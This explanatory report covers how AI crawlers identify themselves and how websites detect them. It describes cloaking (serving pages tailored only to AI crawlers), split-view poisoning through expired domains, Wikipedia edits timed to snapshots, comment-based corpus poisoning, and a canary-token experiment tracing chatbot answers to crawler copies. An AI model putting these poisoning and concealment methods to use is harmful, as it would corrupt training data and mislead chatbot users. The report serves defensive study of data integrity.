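# Crawler identity and the integrity of web data gathered for training AI

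## How AI crawlers identify themselves and how sites recognize them

A web crawler is a program that visits websites and downloads their pages. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s. AI companies now run them too, to collect text for training language models, build search indexes and open pages that chatbot users ask about. Most AI crawlers run by large companies send their name with each request, so that a site's owner can decide whether to admit them. The owner can also use that name to send the crawler a different page from the one people see, and the AI company then stores or reads that version. Whether this endangers AI systems depends on how reliably a site can recognize a crawler and what happens to the page afterwards.

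### From a web page to a training corpus

CCBot is one of the crawlers likely to visit a county museum's page about a lighthouse. It belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a public archive of web pages. Many pretraining corpora, the large bodies of text from which language models first learn, start from that archive. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot can find a page by following a link from another site or by using a sitemap, a list of pages that a site publishes. CCBot sends the museum's server a short request with the page's location and a few lines about the sender. The server replies with a file of HTML, the markup language of web pages, and CCBot stores the file.

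The server reads a request before composing its reply, and web protocols allow it to send different files to different visitors. Sites often have good reasons to do this. A phone needs a different layout from a desktop computer, and a reader in Quebec may want French.

Software next extracts the text, stripping out the markup, menus and footers to leave the main text. The result can differ from what a person would have seen. Many extractors never apply the page's visual styling, so they can keep a sentence that a browser would hide. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, a study that compares what sites send to AI crawlers with what they send to browsers, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) searched for such text in invisible page elements, HTML comments and image descriptions. Text that a person would see can also be missing. The major vendors' crawlers do not run JavaScript, the language of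 programs inside web pages, so they may receive almost no text from a page that uses scripts to assemble it.

Filters then discard documents in the wrong language, very short or repetitive ones, and pages from blocked domains. Many pipelines add a classifier, a small model that scores how closely a document resembles text the corpus builders consider good. Duplicate removal deletes exact copies and near copies, which it finds by comparing overlapping runs of words. A language model trains on what remains, often months after the pages were fetched.

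These steps normally use only the stored copy. Filters check the text as it arrived, and duplicate removal compares it with other documents in the collection. Suppose the museum's server had given CCBot a lighthouse page with one false paragraph in good English. The curation pipeline, from extraction to duplicate removal, would have no copy of the page that human visitors saw, so it could not detect the change.

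### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

A page can also influence a model's answer without being used in training. When someone asks a chatbot when the lighthouse opens, the system may look up pages before it answers, a step called retrieval. It may search an index that a crawler built earlier or send a program to open the museum's page at that moment. Either way, software adds text from the page to the model's input along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Petrarca (2026), in *Google's New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages*, describes Google's process as four stages, starting with retrieving results from Google's own search system. A customized version of the Gemini model works there alongside the company's older ranking and quality systems.

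Retrieval does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a false opening time can spoil answers only while the page or the index still contains it. But it can affect answers within minutes of going online, and it does not go through a curation pipeline first, although a search engine's ranking may keep it out.

### The crawlers and their names

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of the tools that artists and other site owners have against AI crawlers, divides the crawlers by purpose. Training crawlers gather pages for corpora, search crawlers build indexes, and on-demand fetchers open a page in response to a user's question. The companies' own documentation mostly uses the same categories. The names below come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's *Changelog* of its crawling documentation, Meta's *Web crawlers* and Common Crawl. Perplexity's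 come from *Bot reference*, a list kept by Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for many sites.

| Company | Training | Search index | On demand | Publishes network addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Yes, one list per crawler |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | No separate crawler | Googlebot | Google-Agent, Google-GeminiNotebook | Yes |
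| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Yes for training and on-demand crawlers, per Liu and colleagues |
| Perplexity | None | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | None found for PerplexityBot by Liu and colleagues |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | None | None | Yes |

Perplexity's cell is empty because the company wrote on an older help page that it does not build foundation models and so does not pretrain on the pages PerplexityBot collects. The table also leaves out some programs with narrower jobs. OpenAI's OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit, and Anthropic uses the name Claude-Agent for browsers that it hosts and Claude operates on a user's behalf.

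A site owner can refuse to let Google use pages for training Gemini by disallowing Google-Extended in the site's robots.txt file, but no crawler has that name. Google fetches the pages with its existing crawlers, under their existing names. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a product token, a label for a permission. A site's server therefore cannot tell from the crawler's name whether a page will go to Google Search, to Gemini's training or to both. Someone who wanted to plant a special page in Gemini's training data through Googlebot would have to show it to the search engine too.

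Crawlers with separate names may still share data. OpenAI writes that if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use a single crawl for both training and search. A page that the site served to the search crawler can therefore end up in a training corpus. Liu and colleagues note that a company that trains on its users' conversations could also take in web text that an on-demand fetcher brought into those conversations.

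### What a request reveals

A site can examine the name a visitor sends, the network address it comes from, the technical fingerprint of its software, and its behaviour over time. Chen and colleagues divide the signals this way and note that commercial bot-detection services evaluate all four. Some of these signals are much easier to fake than others, and it helps to distinguish pretending to be a particular crawler from hiding that one is a crawler at all.

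Each web request normally carries a **User-Agent string**, a line of text in which the program identifies itself. GPTBot's string opens with the same boilerplate as a browser's, then gives the crawler's name and version, "GPTBot/1.4", and a link to an explanation. OAI-SearchBot's string includes a complete description of Chrome on a Mac before the crawler's name. A server can detect either crawler with a single text comparison. Matching the name is more reliable than matching the whole string, because OpenAI warns that version numbers may change, and in November 2026 Google had to add a missing semicolon to the string it had documented for one of its fetchers.

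A program that gives its own name in the user-agent line is a declared crawler. The name doesn't prove who runs the crawler, because any client can send any string, as Cloudflare reminds users of its own automated browser service. Common Crawl says it knows of other crawlers that call themselves CCBot, the name of its own crawler. An AI company can also send the string of an ordinary browser, which makes its program an anonymous crawler.

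Each request comes from a numerical IP address, and the server sends its reply there. A forger who put OpenAI's address on a request would never receive the page, because the reply would go to OpenAI, so the address is much better evidence of a crawler's identity than the name it gives. A site can compare the address with the list that the crawler's operator publishes. OpenAI keeps a separate file for each of its crawlers, and Anthropic says that a source address on its list indicates a crawler coming from Anthropic. Anthropic's list is fairly new. Liu and colleagues found none for ClaudeBot in their 2025 paper, and their failure to find one for PerplexityBot may also be out of date. Some lists cover very few addresses. Three of the address blocks that Common Crawl gave for CCBot in November 2024 contain just twenty addresses in total.

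Some operators offer a second check through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Google describes it in four steps:

1. Take the visitor's IP address from the server's log and look up the name registered for it. This is a reverse DNS lookup.
2. Check that the name belongs to one of Google's domains.
3. Look up that name in the ordinary direction, to get an address.
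4. Check that this address is the one in the log.

The last two steps are needed because whoever controls an address also controls its reverse entry and could enter a name that looks like Google's, but only Google can make a name in its own domain point back to the address. Common Crawl supports the same test for CCBot's dedicated addresses, although its list includes one block of IPv6 addresses without reverse entries.

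A match with a Google domain does not prove that a visitor is Googlebot. Google uses different hostname patterns for its common crawlers, its special-purpose crawlers and its user-triggered fetchers, and one pattern in the last group covers fetches by websites that Google's cloud customers run. To confirm that a visitor is Googlebot, a site has to check for Googlebot's own pattern.

A declared crawler whose claim passes such a test is a verified crawler. Some Google programs have also begun, experimentally, to sign their requests cryptographically. An address check cannot expose a crawler that makes no claim about its identity. An operator who wants to stay anonymous can use addresses from a cloud provider or a household connection, which appear on no list of crawler addresses.

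**Fingerprints.** Before sending a page over an encrypted connection, the server and the visitor's software agree on how to encrypt it, using a protocol called TLS. The visitor's software first sends a list of the methods and extensions it supports, and the list's contents and order vary between programs. Chrome's list differs from that of a simple download script, so a server has grounds to doubt a Chrome User-Agent string that arrives with a script's TLS list. The site can also send a small JavaScript program to check whether the visitor runs it and, if so, to collect details about the screen, fonts and graphics hardware. A visitor that claims to be Chrome but never runs scripts looks suspicious.

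Faking a fingerprint takes more skill than changing a line of text, but it is quite feasible. Chen and colleagues ran their measurements with a plain download program that reproduced Chrome's TLS fingerprint, and with automated real browsers. Newer AI agents that operate a browser for a user do not need to fake anything, because the browser is real. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of seven such agents, found that browser fingerprints did little to distinguish agents that used the same browser.

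**Behaviour.** In the same study, typing, scrolling and mouse movement worked far better, separating the agents from people and from one another. The study's detector caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. Bulk crawlers neither type nor scroll, but a site may recognize them by other patterns, such as requesting hundreds of pages in a steady rhythm, following links in an order no reader would choose, or skipping the images. A crawler can imitate human pace only by slowing down, which is a serious drawback for a company that wants billions of pages. The site, however, needs to see several requests before a pattern appears, and by then it has already answered the first ones.

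Sites use fingerprints and behaviour mainly to detect visitors that hide their identity. A site doesn't need either to single out GPTBot, because GPTBot sends its name. An impostor using that name would also get any page meant for GPTBot, but this matters little if the aim is for the real GPTBot to get it.

### robots.txt

Site owners state their wishes to crawlers in a text file called robots.txt, at the top level of the site. A short one might read:

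```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The site's owner uses the first rule to ask GPTBot to stay off the whole site, and the second to ask every other crawler to stay out of one directory. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the robots.txt format as a standard in 2022. A crawler that follows it downloads the file, finds the group of rules with its own name, and skips the paths the owner has disallowed. The file doesn't block requests, so if a crawler ignores it and requests a page in /drafts/, a server with no other protection will send the page. Liu and colleagues call robots.txt an honor-based system. When they tested crawlers on their own websites, most large AI companies' crawlers complied, but ByteDance's did not.

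Compliance with robots.txt is weakest among on-demand fetchers. The companies argue that a person asked for the page, so the visit is more like browsing than crawling. Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, and Meta says that Meta-ExternalFetcher may bypass it. OpenAI used to list ChatGPT-User among the programs that robots.txt governed, but PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that the company removed that wording on December 9, 2025. OpenAI's page now says the rules "may not apply". Anthropic, by contrast, says all three of its robots, including Claude-User, honor the file.

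On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared addition to robots.txt. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the site owner writes a policy token, `__usage_ai-training`, in place of a crawler's name, and the rules beneath it express a preference about training to every participating company. An owner can refuse training on the whole site but permit it for certain parts, such as press releases. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI has promised support "in the coming months". Anthropic says it has begun to recognize the signal and is extending it across its services, though a rule that names ClaudeBot will still take priority. The effort is voluntary, as OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says, and the token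 gives owners a simpler way to make the request but no new way to enforce it.

Robots.txt is almost irrelevant to the integrity of training data. Sites use it to keep unwanted crawlers away, but a person who hopes to plant text in a corpus will write a file that admits every crawler.

### Content delivery networks

Site owners who want to do more than ask crawlers to stay away can block them. In a 2026 workshop report, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) distinguishes declarations such as robots.txt from active measures such as paywalls. In practice, another company often does the blocking. A content delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare or Akamai, places its own servers between a website and the public. It answers requests on the site's behalf, passes some to the site's own server, and can turn away those it judges unwelcome. The museum's staff may therefore never see CCBot's request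 or examine its TLS fingerprint.

This leaves a few organizations to do much of the work of recognizing crawlers. Cloudflare keeps a directory of verified bots and sets the requirements for joining it. According to Cloudflare's *IP validation* page, an operator can supply either a public list of fixed IP addresses that nobody else uses or the domain names to which its addresses resolve in reverse DNS. It must also supply a pattern that matches its User-Agent string, and Cloudflare rejects patterns so general that they would match common software. In August 2025, Cloudflare announced in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that it had removed Perplexity from its verified bots after concluding that the company was also crawling without its declared names.

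In its advice to advertisers, OpenAI tells site owners whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt first and then the bot protection run by Cloudflare, Akamai or others, since a crawler has to get past both. A site's robots.txt can allow ChatGPT-User while its CDN blocks it, and Chen and colleagues found that most refusals of on-demand fetchers do not appear in any robots.txt file. CDNs also treat crawlers from the same company differently. In *How OpenAI became the majority player*, Akamai reports that its customers block or slow ChatGPT-User far more than GPTBot or OAI-SearchBot.

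A CDN that recognizes a crawler can refuse it or send it something other than the requested page. Liu and colleagues list an error message, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop programs) and fake content among the possible replies, and cite a Cloudflare product as an example of the last. A commercial product therefore already sends AI crawlers a different page, as a defence for sites that do not want their text taken.

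### Tailored pages and data poisoning

A tailored page is a version of a page that a site serves only to visitors it recognizes as AI crawlers. Serving one is called cloaking. Suppose a lighthouse museum's server checks each User-Agent string for "ChatGPT-User". People see the lighthouse's history and its free opening hours, while ChatGPT-User receives the same history plus a paragraph about having to book through a particular tour company.

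Spammers were already using this technique some two decades ago to show search engines one page and people another. Chen and colleagues observe that a person who clicked on the search result back then landed on the site and could see that something was wrong. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer, however, may never open the page.

Chen and colleagues use the word "cloaking" only for changes in content. They exclude outright refusals, since the crawler can tell that it has received no page. They distinguish a shortened page, a substituted page, a page with extra text, and text addressed to the model, such as an instruction. Their list also includes a harmless case, in which a site sends a ready-assembled copy to crawlers that cannot run its scripts. A difference between two copies of a page does not prove cloaking, because advertisements, timestamps and layout tests change many pages from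 one fetch to the next. This variation is called page churn.

Data poisoning means placing content where a model will learn from it or read it, to change what the model does. For example, a padlock maker might publish several hundred invented customer reviews across different websites, in the hope that a future model will describe its padlock as the safest on the market. The maker doesn't need cloaking, because the reviews can stand in public view. Cloaking need not involve poisoning either, as the ready-assembled copies show. Someone can combine the two by putting the planted text on a page tailored to the crawler, which collects the text while the site's human readers have no chance to object.

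## What an attacker gains by recognizing the crawler

The padlock maker's invented reviews could reach a training corpus from an ordinary public page. Showing them only to GPTBot takes more work, because someone must control a web server and keep its rules up to date. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on what text the attacker wants to plant, whose model they want to change and who would object if they saw it.

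### Who decides what a visitor gets

Chen and colleagues write a server's response as C(u, π), where u is the page and π is the visitor, described by the name it declares, the software it uses and the network it connects from. On most pages π makes little difference, but on a tailored page it determines what the visitor reads. To create such a page, an attacker has to control C, which is harder than adding text to a page. Someone who comments on a news site can change the text that every visitor gets, but cannot vary it by visitor.

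The site's owner fully controls C. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) assumes this kind of attacker, who runs a web server, knows how requests from AI agents differ from people's, and wants to take over an agent without its user noticing. Owners can also have milder motives, such as selling space for sponsored text or feeding decoys to scrapers.

An intruder can take control of C on someone else's site. Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026), a case report from a website security company, describes a hacked site that looked normal to visitors but served search crawlers a long list of gambling advertisements. Intruders can also get in through a supplier. According to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026), someone paid a six-figure sum for a portfolio of WordPress plugins with a total of 400,000 installations. The buyer's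 first code change added a backdoor, which sat unused for eight months. In April 2026 it began adding spam links, redirects and fake pages to the sites, and The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* reports that only Googlebot received them.

Control of a domain can also change hands legally. People rent domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. Existing links to it then lead to the new owner's site.

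Intermediaries such as CDNs can also send crawlers different content. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the popular sites that Chen and colleagues measured, so someone who misused either network could reach far more pages than someone who broke into sites one at a time. That danger is hypothetical, but an intermediary has already built a page of sponsored copy for one news publisher's AI visitors.

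### Aim, concealment and timing

False text on an ordinary public page reaches every crawler that visits. A server that recognizes crawlers can send the false text to ClaudeBot and the accurate page to GPTBot, so that only Anthropic's corpus contains the falsehood. It can also send different pages to crawlers from the same company. For example, a museum's website could give GPTBot a false history of a lighthouse and ChatGPT-User the true one. If someone later asked ChatGPT to check the website to find out where the model got its story, it would find only the true history.

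This precision has limits, because some crawls feed several products and anyone can build a corpus from CCBot's copies. The padlock maker doesn't need precision, since it wants all chatbots to recommend its padlock. Precision matters more to an attacker with a grudge against one AI company or a stake in one model's answers.

More attackers benefit from hiding planted text from everyone but the crawler. If the text is public, a reader may complain, an editor may delete it, and a search engine may demote the site. Zychlinski's attacker avoids all three by sending the harmless page to people and to Googlebot. Checking visitors' IP addresses also hides the text from many investigators. Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* describes malware that checks whether a visitor's address is in one of Google's network blocks, so an investigator who claims to be Googlebot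 from another address sees nothing unusual.

The owner of the hacked site in Sucuri's gambling case found the spam by looking the site up on Google. Site owners can seldom check what a training crawler collected in this way. Anyone can look through Common Crawl's archive, but outsiders cannot browse the pages that GPTBot collected. The attacker still has to hide the code that serves crawlers different content, and on a hacked site somebody may find it. Austin Ginder, who runs a hosting company, discovered the plugin backdoor, and WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins in one day.

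The remaining gain is timing. A person who plants text in public has to leave it up until the right crawler comes by, usually without knowing when that will be. An attacker whose server recognizes the crawler doesn't need to predict the visit, because the server chooses its reply when the request arrives. The server's log also records the time of each request and the name and address behind it. From the log, the attacker can tell that the crawler has taken the text, but not whether the text survived the curation pipeline or whether anyone trained on it.

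### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an attacker could get altered data into a training set by relying on timing alone. Many earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter the set and studied the resulting damage.

One attack depends on datasets that are lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers of such lists from distributing the images themselves, so people who want to train on the images download them from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired. Whoever buys one can put a different image at the listed address, and every later download will include it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view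 poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

Researchers checked which expired domains were for sale in ten datasets that list the web addresses of images. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same share of COYO-700M. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

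The estimate is the price of poisoning image datasets distributed as lists of links, not text corpora. Common Crawl keeps its own copies of pages, so someone who buys an expired domain can change what CCBot collects on its next visit but not what is already in the archive.

In the researchers' test, replacing a small share of the training images was enough to do damage. They chose ten pictures and, for each, replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in a local copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave 60% of the chosen pictures the wrong label the researchers had picked. In a parallel test, a safety filter built on the model flagged 90% of the harmless target pictures as unsafe.

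Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets and found no sign that anyone had already carried out the attack. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the poisoning attacks in the research literature as designed by researchers, but it also reports that text from decoy tools in use has reached Common Crawl.

The 2023 study also showed that a server's owner can learn a lot about downloads of a dataset just by logging requests. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every image request with an error and kept a log. About six requests arrived every second. Most downloaders went through a dataset's list in order, so the researchers could distinguish separate downloads of the same dataset. Some finished in hours, while others took weeks. About 77% of the traffic carried one User-Agent string, which falsely identified the client as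 a 2020 version of Firefox. The string came from img2dataset, a popular download tool. It didn't include the tool's name, but the outdated browser version made the tool's requests easy to recognize.

The other attack doesn't require owning anything, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. AI developers usually train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism on the site within minutes, but a false sentence that is live when the snapshot software copies the article stays in that snapshot. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They call an edit timed this way frontrunning poisoning.

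They used the accuracy of these predictions and the usual speed of corrections to estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier targets, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. These estimates don't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive IP addresses, which would make an attack on that scale unlikely. The researchers made no edits themselves.

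In both attacks, anyone can see the false copy while it is online. A person who visits the resold domain gets the same image as the dataset's users, and a person who reads the Wikipedia article in those few minutes sees the edit.

| Attack | Who gets the planted copy | Who has a clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| Open poisoning | Every visitor, human or crawler | Nobody, unless an older copy survives |
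| Content changed after indexing | Every visitor after the change | The maintainer and earlier downloaders, if they kept the files |
| Edit timed to a snapshot | Readers until someone removes it, then every user of the snapshot | Readers before and after the edit |
| Tailored page | Only the crawlers that the server picks out, then anyone who uses their copies | Everyone else, at the same moment |

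### Hashes and slower snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash with each link to protect against the resale of domains. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The maintainer publishes the hash of each image as first collected. A later user downloads the file from the same address, computes its hash and discards the file if the two hashes differ.

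Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with such hashes, and the researchers added an option to img2dataset that checks them. The check also rejects many harmless images, because websites routinely resize and recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded two thirds of the dataset to guard against an attack that nobody had seen. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and Carlini and colleagues explain that "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three more datasets appeared after the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

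The defence against timed edits is to make a false edit stay live for longer than Δ, the time moderators need to catch it, before it can enter the snapshot. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a whole day, so that an attacker could not predict when a given article would be copied. The researchers calculate that this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single false edit, assuming an average Δ of 2.5 hours. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By the paper's figures, waiting a day would catch 90% of the vandalism that volunteers eventually revert, while waiting five minutes would catch 50%.

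Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out but may not have changed its procedure. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, still describes the snapshots as happening at known times, although that description may come from the 2023 paper. The agencies recommend both of the paper's defences and add that the maintainers of link lists should download the content again periodically to check for changes.

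### When the first copy is already false

A matching hash is evidence that nobody has altered a page since it was crawled, but it doesn't show whether someone altered the page before then. Suppose an intruder on the lighthouse museum's server sends CCBot a page with a false paragraph, x_A, and sends people the honest page, x_H. Common Crawl stores x_A. Even if it published the hash H(x_A) within a second, everyone who later used the archive would find that their copy matched, because the intruder added the false paragraph before Common Crawl received the page.

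With a list of links, the check could even backfire. Suppose a declared crawler built the list and computed the hashes from the pages it received. If a user later downloads the museum's page with a tool that presents itself as a browser, as img2dataset did, the server sends the honest page. Its hash, H(x_H), doesn't match the listed H(x_A), so the software discards the good copy.

Slower snapshots don't help either. They normally work because volunteers can see the edit, which keeps Δ to a matter of hours. If only CCBot receives a paragraph, volunteers never see it and won't revert it, however long the archive waits. Copying pages in random order doesn't help because the server can send that paragraph whenever the crawler visits.

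Carlini and colleagues note that users of web datasets take several things on trust, including that websites deliver the same content at each address. They also point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with, and NSA and its partners say the same of crawled data in general. Both groups suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image with its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. This would make poisoning harder, but it works better for common knowledge than for facts that may appear on only one site, such as a small museum's opening hours. The agencies advise organizations that lack the resources to check crawled data to avoid it until there is a better basis for trust. To catch a tailored page directly, a collector would need a second copy of the same page, fetched by another route at about the same time.

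### Whether open poisoning is enough

An attacker may not need any of this. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted by software on other people's websites would end up in a pretraining corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they swapped existing comments for planted ones in the stored copies, then ran the pages through text extraction and the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplied together:

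0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models with as few as 250 training documents. To place that many, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The 3.4% figure is probably too high, because it includes comment sections where a stranger could not post. Still, an attacker who posts comments doesn't need to run a server, recognize a crawler or know which pages it will visit. Hardly anyone will bother to remove a planted comment that just adds another favourable opinion of a padlock.

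Running the website improves these odds. The owner of a page doesn't have to find an open comment section, so if the other two probabilities stayed the same, about 4% of attempts would succeed and roughly 6,300 pages would be enough. But this gain comes from controlling the page, and the owner would have it even if every visitor could see the text. Recognizing the crawler doesn't help get text past the filters. Showing it different text also creates a risk that open poisoning avoids. If anyone managed to obtain two versions of one page from the same server in the same minute, the difference would be much harder to explain innocently than a false review.

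The objection is right about bland text that nobody would remove, and most attackers planting such text could do without crawler recognition. The objection is weaker where someone would have the text removed. A false paragraph on the museum's own website would last only until a member of staff read it, and a false accusation in a newspaper would bring a lawyer's letter. An intruder who wants to use such a site's reputation for more than a few hours has to hide the text from the site's readers. Comments also can't target one AI company, because every crawler that collects the page receives them.

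The arithmetic also applies only to training. When a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question, an attacker may need only one tailored copy, not 250 documents. If the false claim were public, a user who followed the link would see the chatbot's source and might judge it for themselves. But when only the crawler gets the tailored page, a user who checks why the lighthouse requires a booking finds free opening hours, and will probably conclude that the chatbot made the booking up.

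## Experiments with websites that show each crawler different text

When a website shows a crawler different text, that text can mislead people only if it appears in a chatbot's answer. This is hard to trace on someone else's website because outsiders can't see the server's log or the text the chatbot looked up. Several groups have therefore built their own websites, sent different text to different visitors, and asked chatbots about it.

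### Twenty websites with ten changeable facts each

The largest of these experiments used canary tokens, which are made-up details each given to only one recipient, so that a repeated detail can be traced to the recipient who got it. The researchers registered 20 domains and put a small website about a fictional person or company on each. One site described a surrealist painter, and another described an energy drink. People wrote the text and left ten blanks in it. On the painter's site, the blanks included her birthplace, her art school and the title of her best-known painting.

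The server filled in the blanks when a visitor arrived. It identified each visitor by its User-Agent string and its autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network, usually run by a single organization, that the visitor's IP address belongs to. The server gave each combination of string and ASN its own set of facts and reused them on later visits. An impostor using Googlebot's name on a rented server would therefore get a page about a different painter than the real Googlebot would. The real Googlebot also counted as a new visitor when the browser version in its string changed. Counted this way, an average site had 592 visitors.

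To attract crawlers, the researchers submitted the sites to the search engines Google, Bing and Brave and linked to them from four existing websites. Two months later, they questioned 22 chatbots in several rounds during March and April 2026. In each question, they gave the subject's exact name and a short description, but not the site's address, and told the chatbot to search the internet. They then asked whether other versions of the site existed.

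The researchers linked a chatbot ℓ to a visitor s if

T_ℓ(s) ≥ 2 and W_ℓ(s) ≥ 1

T is the number of facts in the chatbot's answers that the server had given only to that visitor, and W is the number of conversations in which such facts appeared. With these settings, meeting the first condition guarantees the second, so the rule requires only two matching facts.

Why two? The shortest list from which the server drew its facts had 4,761 possible values. A chatbot that picked a value from that list at random would match one particular visitor only once in 4,761 tries. But with 592 visitors, the guess would match somebody's version about 12% of the time, so a single match proves little. The chance that two guesses both match the same visitor is much smaller:

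592 ÷ 4,761² ≈ 1 in 38,000

Chatbots are more likely to invent a common name than a rare one. The researchers also threw out any match that had an obvious innocent explanation. They discarded numbers, because a chatbot may mention a year for other reasons. They also discarded words that were part of a longer token, such as "Port" in "West Port". These and similar exclusions removed 928 of the 2,325 matches in the first round.

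Most of the important links between chatbots and crawlers rest on far more than two facts. For example, Alibaba's Qwen repeated 103 facts that the server had sent to Googlebot, from all 20 sites. A few links are weak, such as the one between the Korean chatbot Solar and a visitor that presented itself as Firefox, which rests on two facts from one site.

### Whose copy the chatbot used

The researchers traced 18 of the 22 chatbots to at least one visitor. They got nothing usable from the other four, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, which often replied that they could find no such person or company. The table lists the links from all rounds.

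| Visitor that received the facts | Chatbots that repeated them |
|---|---|
| Googlebot | Gemini, Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3 |
| Bravebot, the crawler of Brave's search engine | Claude, Venice, Mistral's Vibe |
| Bingbot | Microsoft's Copilot |
| Another crawler run by the chatbot's own company | ChatGPT, Duck.ai, Baidu's ERNIE, IBM's Granite, Llama, Amazon's Nova, Perplexity |
| An apparent browser | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

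In the first round, ten chatbots repeated facts sent to Googlebot, Bingbot or Bravebot. This is unsurprising for Gemini and Copilot, because Google and Microsoft own those search engines. The other eight depended on another company's crawler, as did Step-3 in a later round. Some of these arrangements, such as Claude's use of Brave, were already public, but the researchers found no public record that Qwen or Perplexity used Google's copies.

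All the Googlebot visits behind these matches came from Google's own network. Brave does not publish its network numbers, but its search results showed facts that the server had sent to Bravebot on the network those visits came from. The matches therefore cannot be explained by other bots posing as these crawlers. The researchers concluded that the chatbots used search results rather than opening the pages themselves.

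Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, describes a similar test on a real site. Reddit says it created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity produced the post's contents "within hours". Reddit argues that Perplexity must have obtained them from Google's results pages, directly or through a supplier. SerpApi, one of the scraping companies, says it strongly disagrees with the allegations. The complaint is one side's account, but the canary-token study independently found text from Google's copies of pages in Perplexity's answers.

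The researchers traced none of Claude's answers to Anthropic's own crawlers, so to change what Claude said about the painter, an attacker's server would have had to look for Bravebot rather than "Claude-User". ChatGPT's answers came from pages sent to OAI-SearchBot, not to ChatGPT-User or GPTBot.

The wording of the question probably also affects which crawler fetches a page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group from the one that measured cloaking, put a page's address in every question. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems then opened the page with ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. A person who asks a chatbot to read the lighthouse museum's website may therefore get text fetched by one crawler, while a person who just asks for the lighthouse's opening hours gets text fetched by another. An attacker who wants to mislead both people may have to recognize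 both crawlers.

A page tailored to Googlebot can reach more chatbots than one tailored to an AI company's fetcher, but it is less precise and harder to hide. The false text could reach users of Gemini, Grok, Qwen and several others, even if the attacker wanted to target only one of them. It could also appear in Google's own results, where the owner of the hacked site found the gambling advertisements. If an attacker instead follows Zychlinski's plan and shows Googlebot the harmless page, any chatbot that relies on Google's copy will also get the harmless page.

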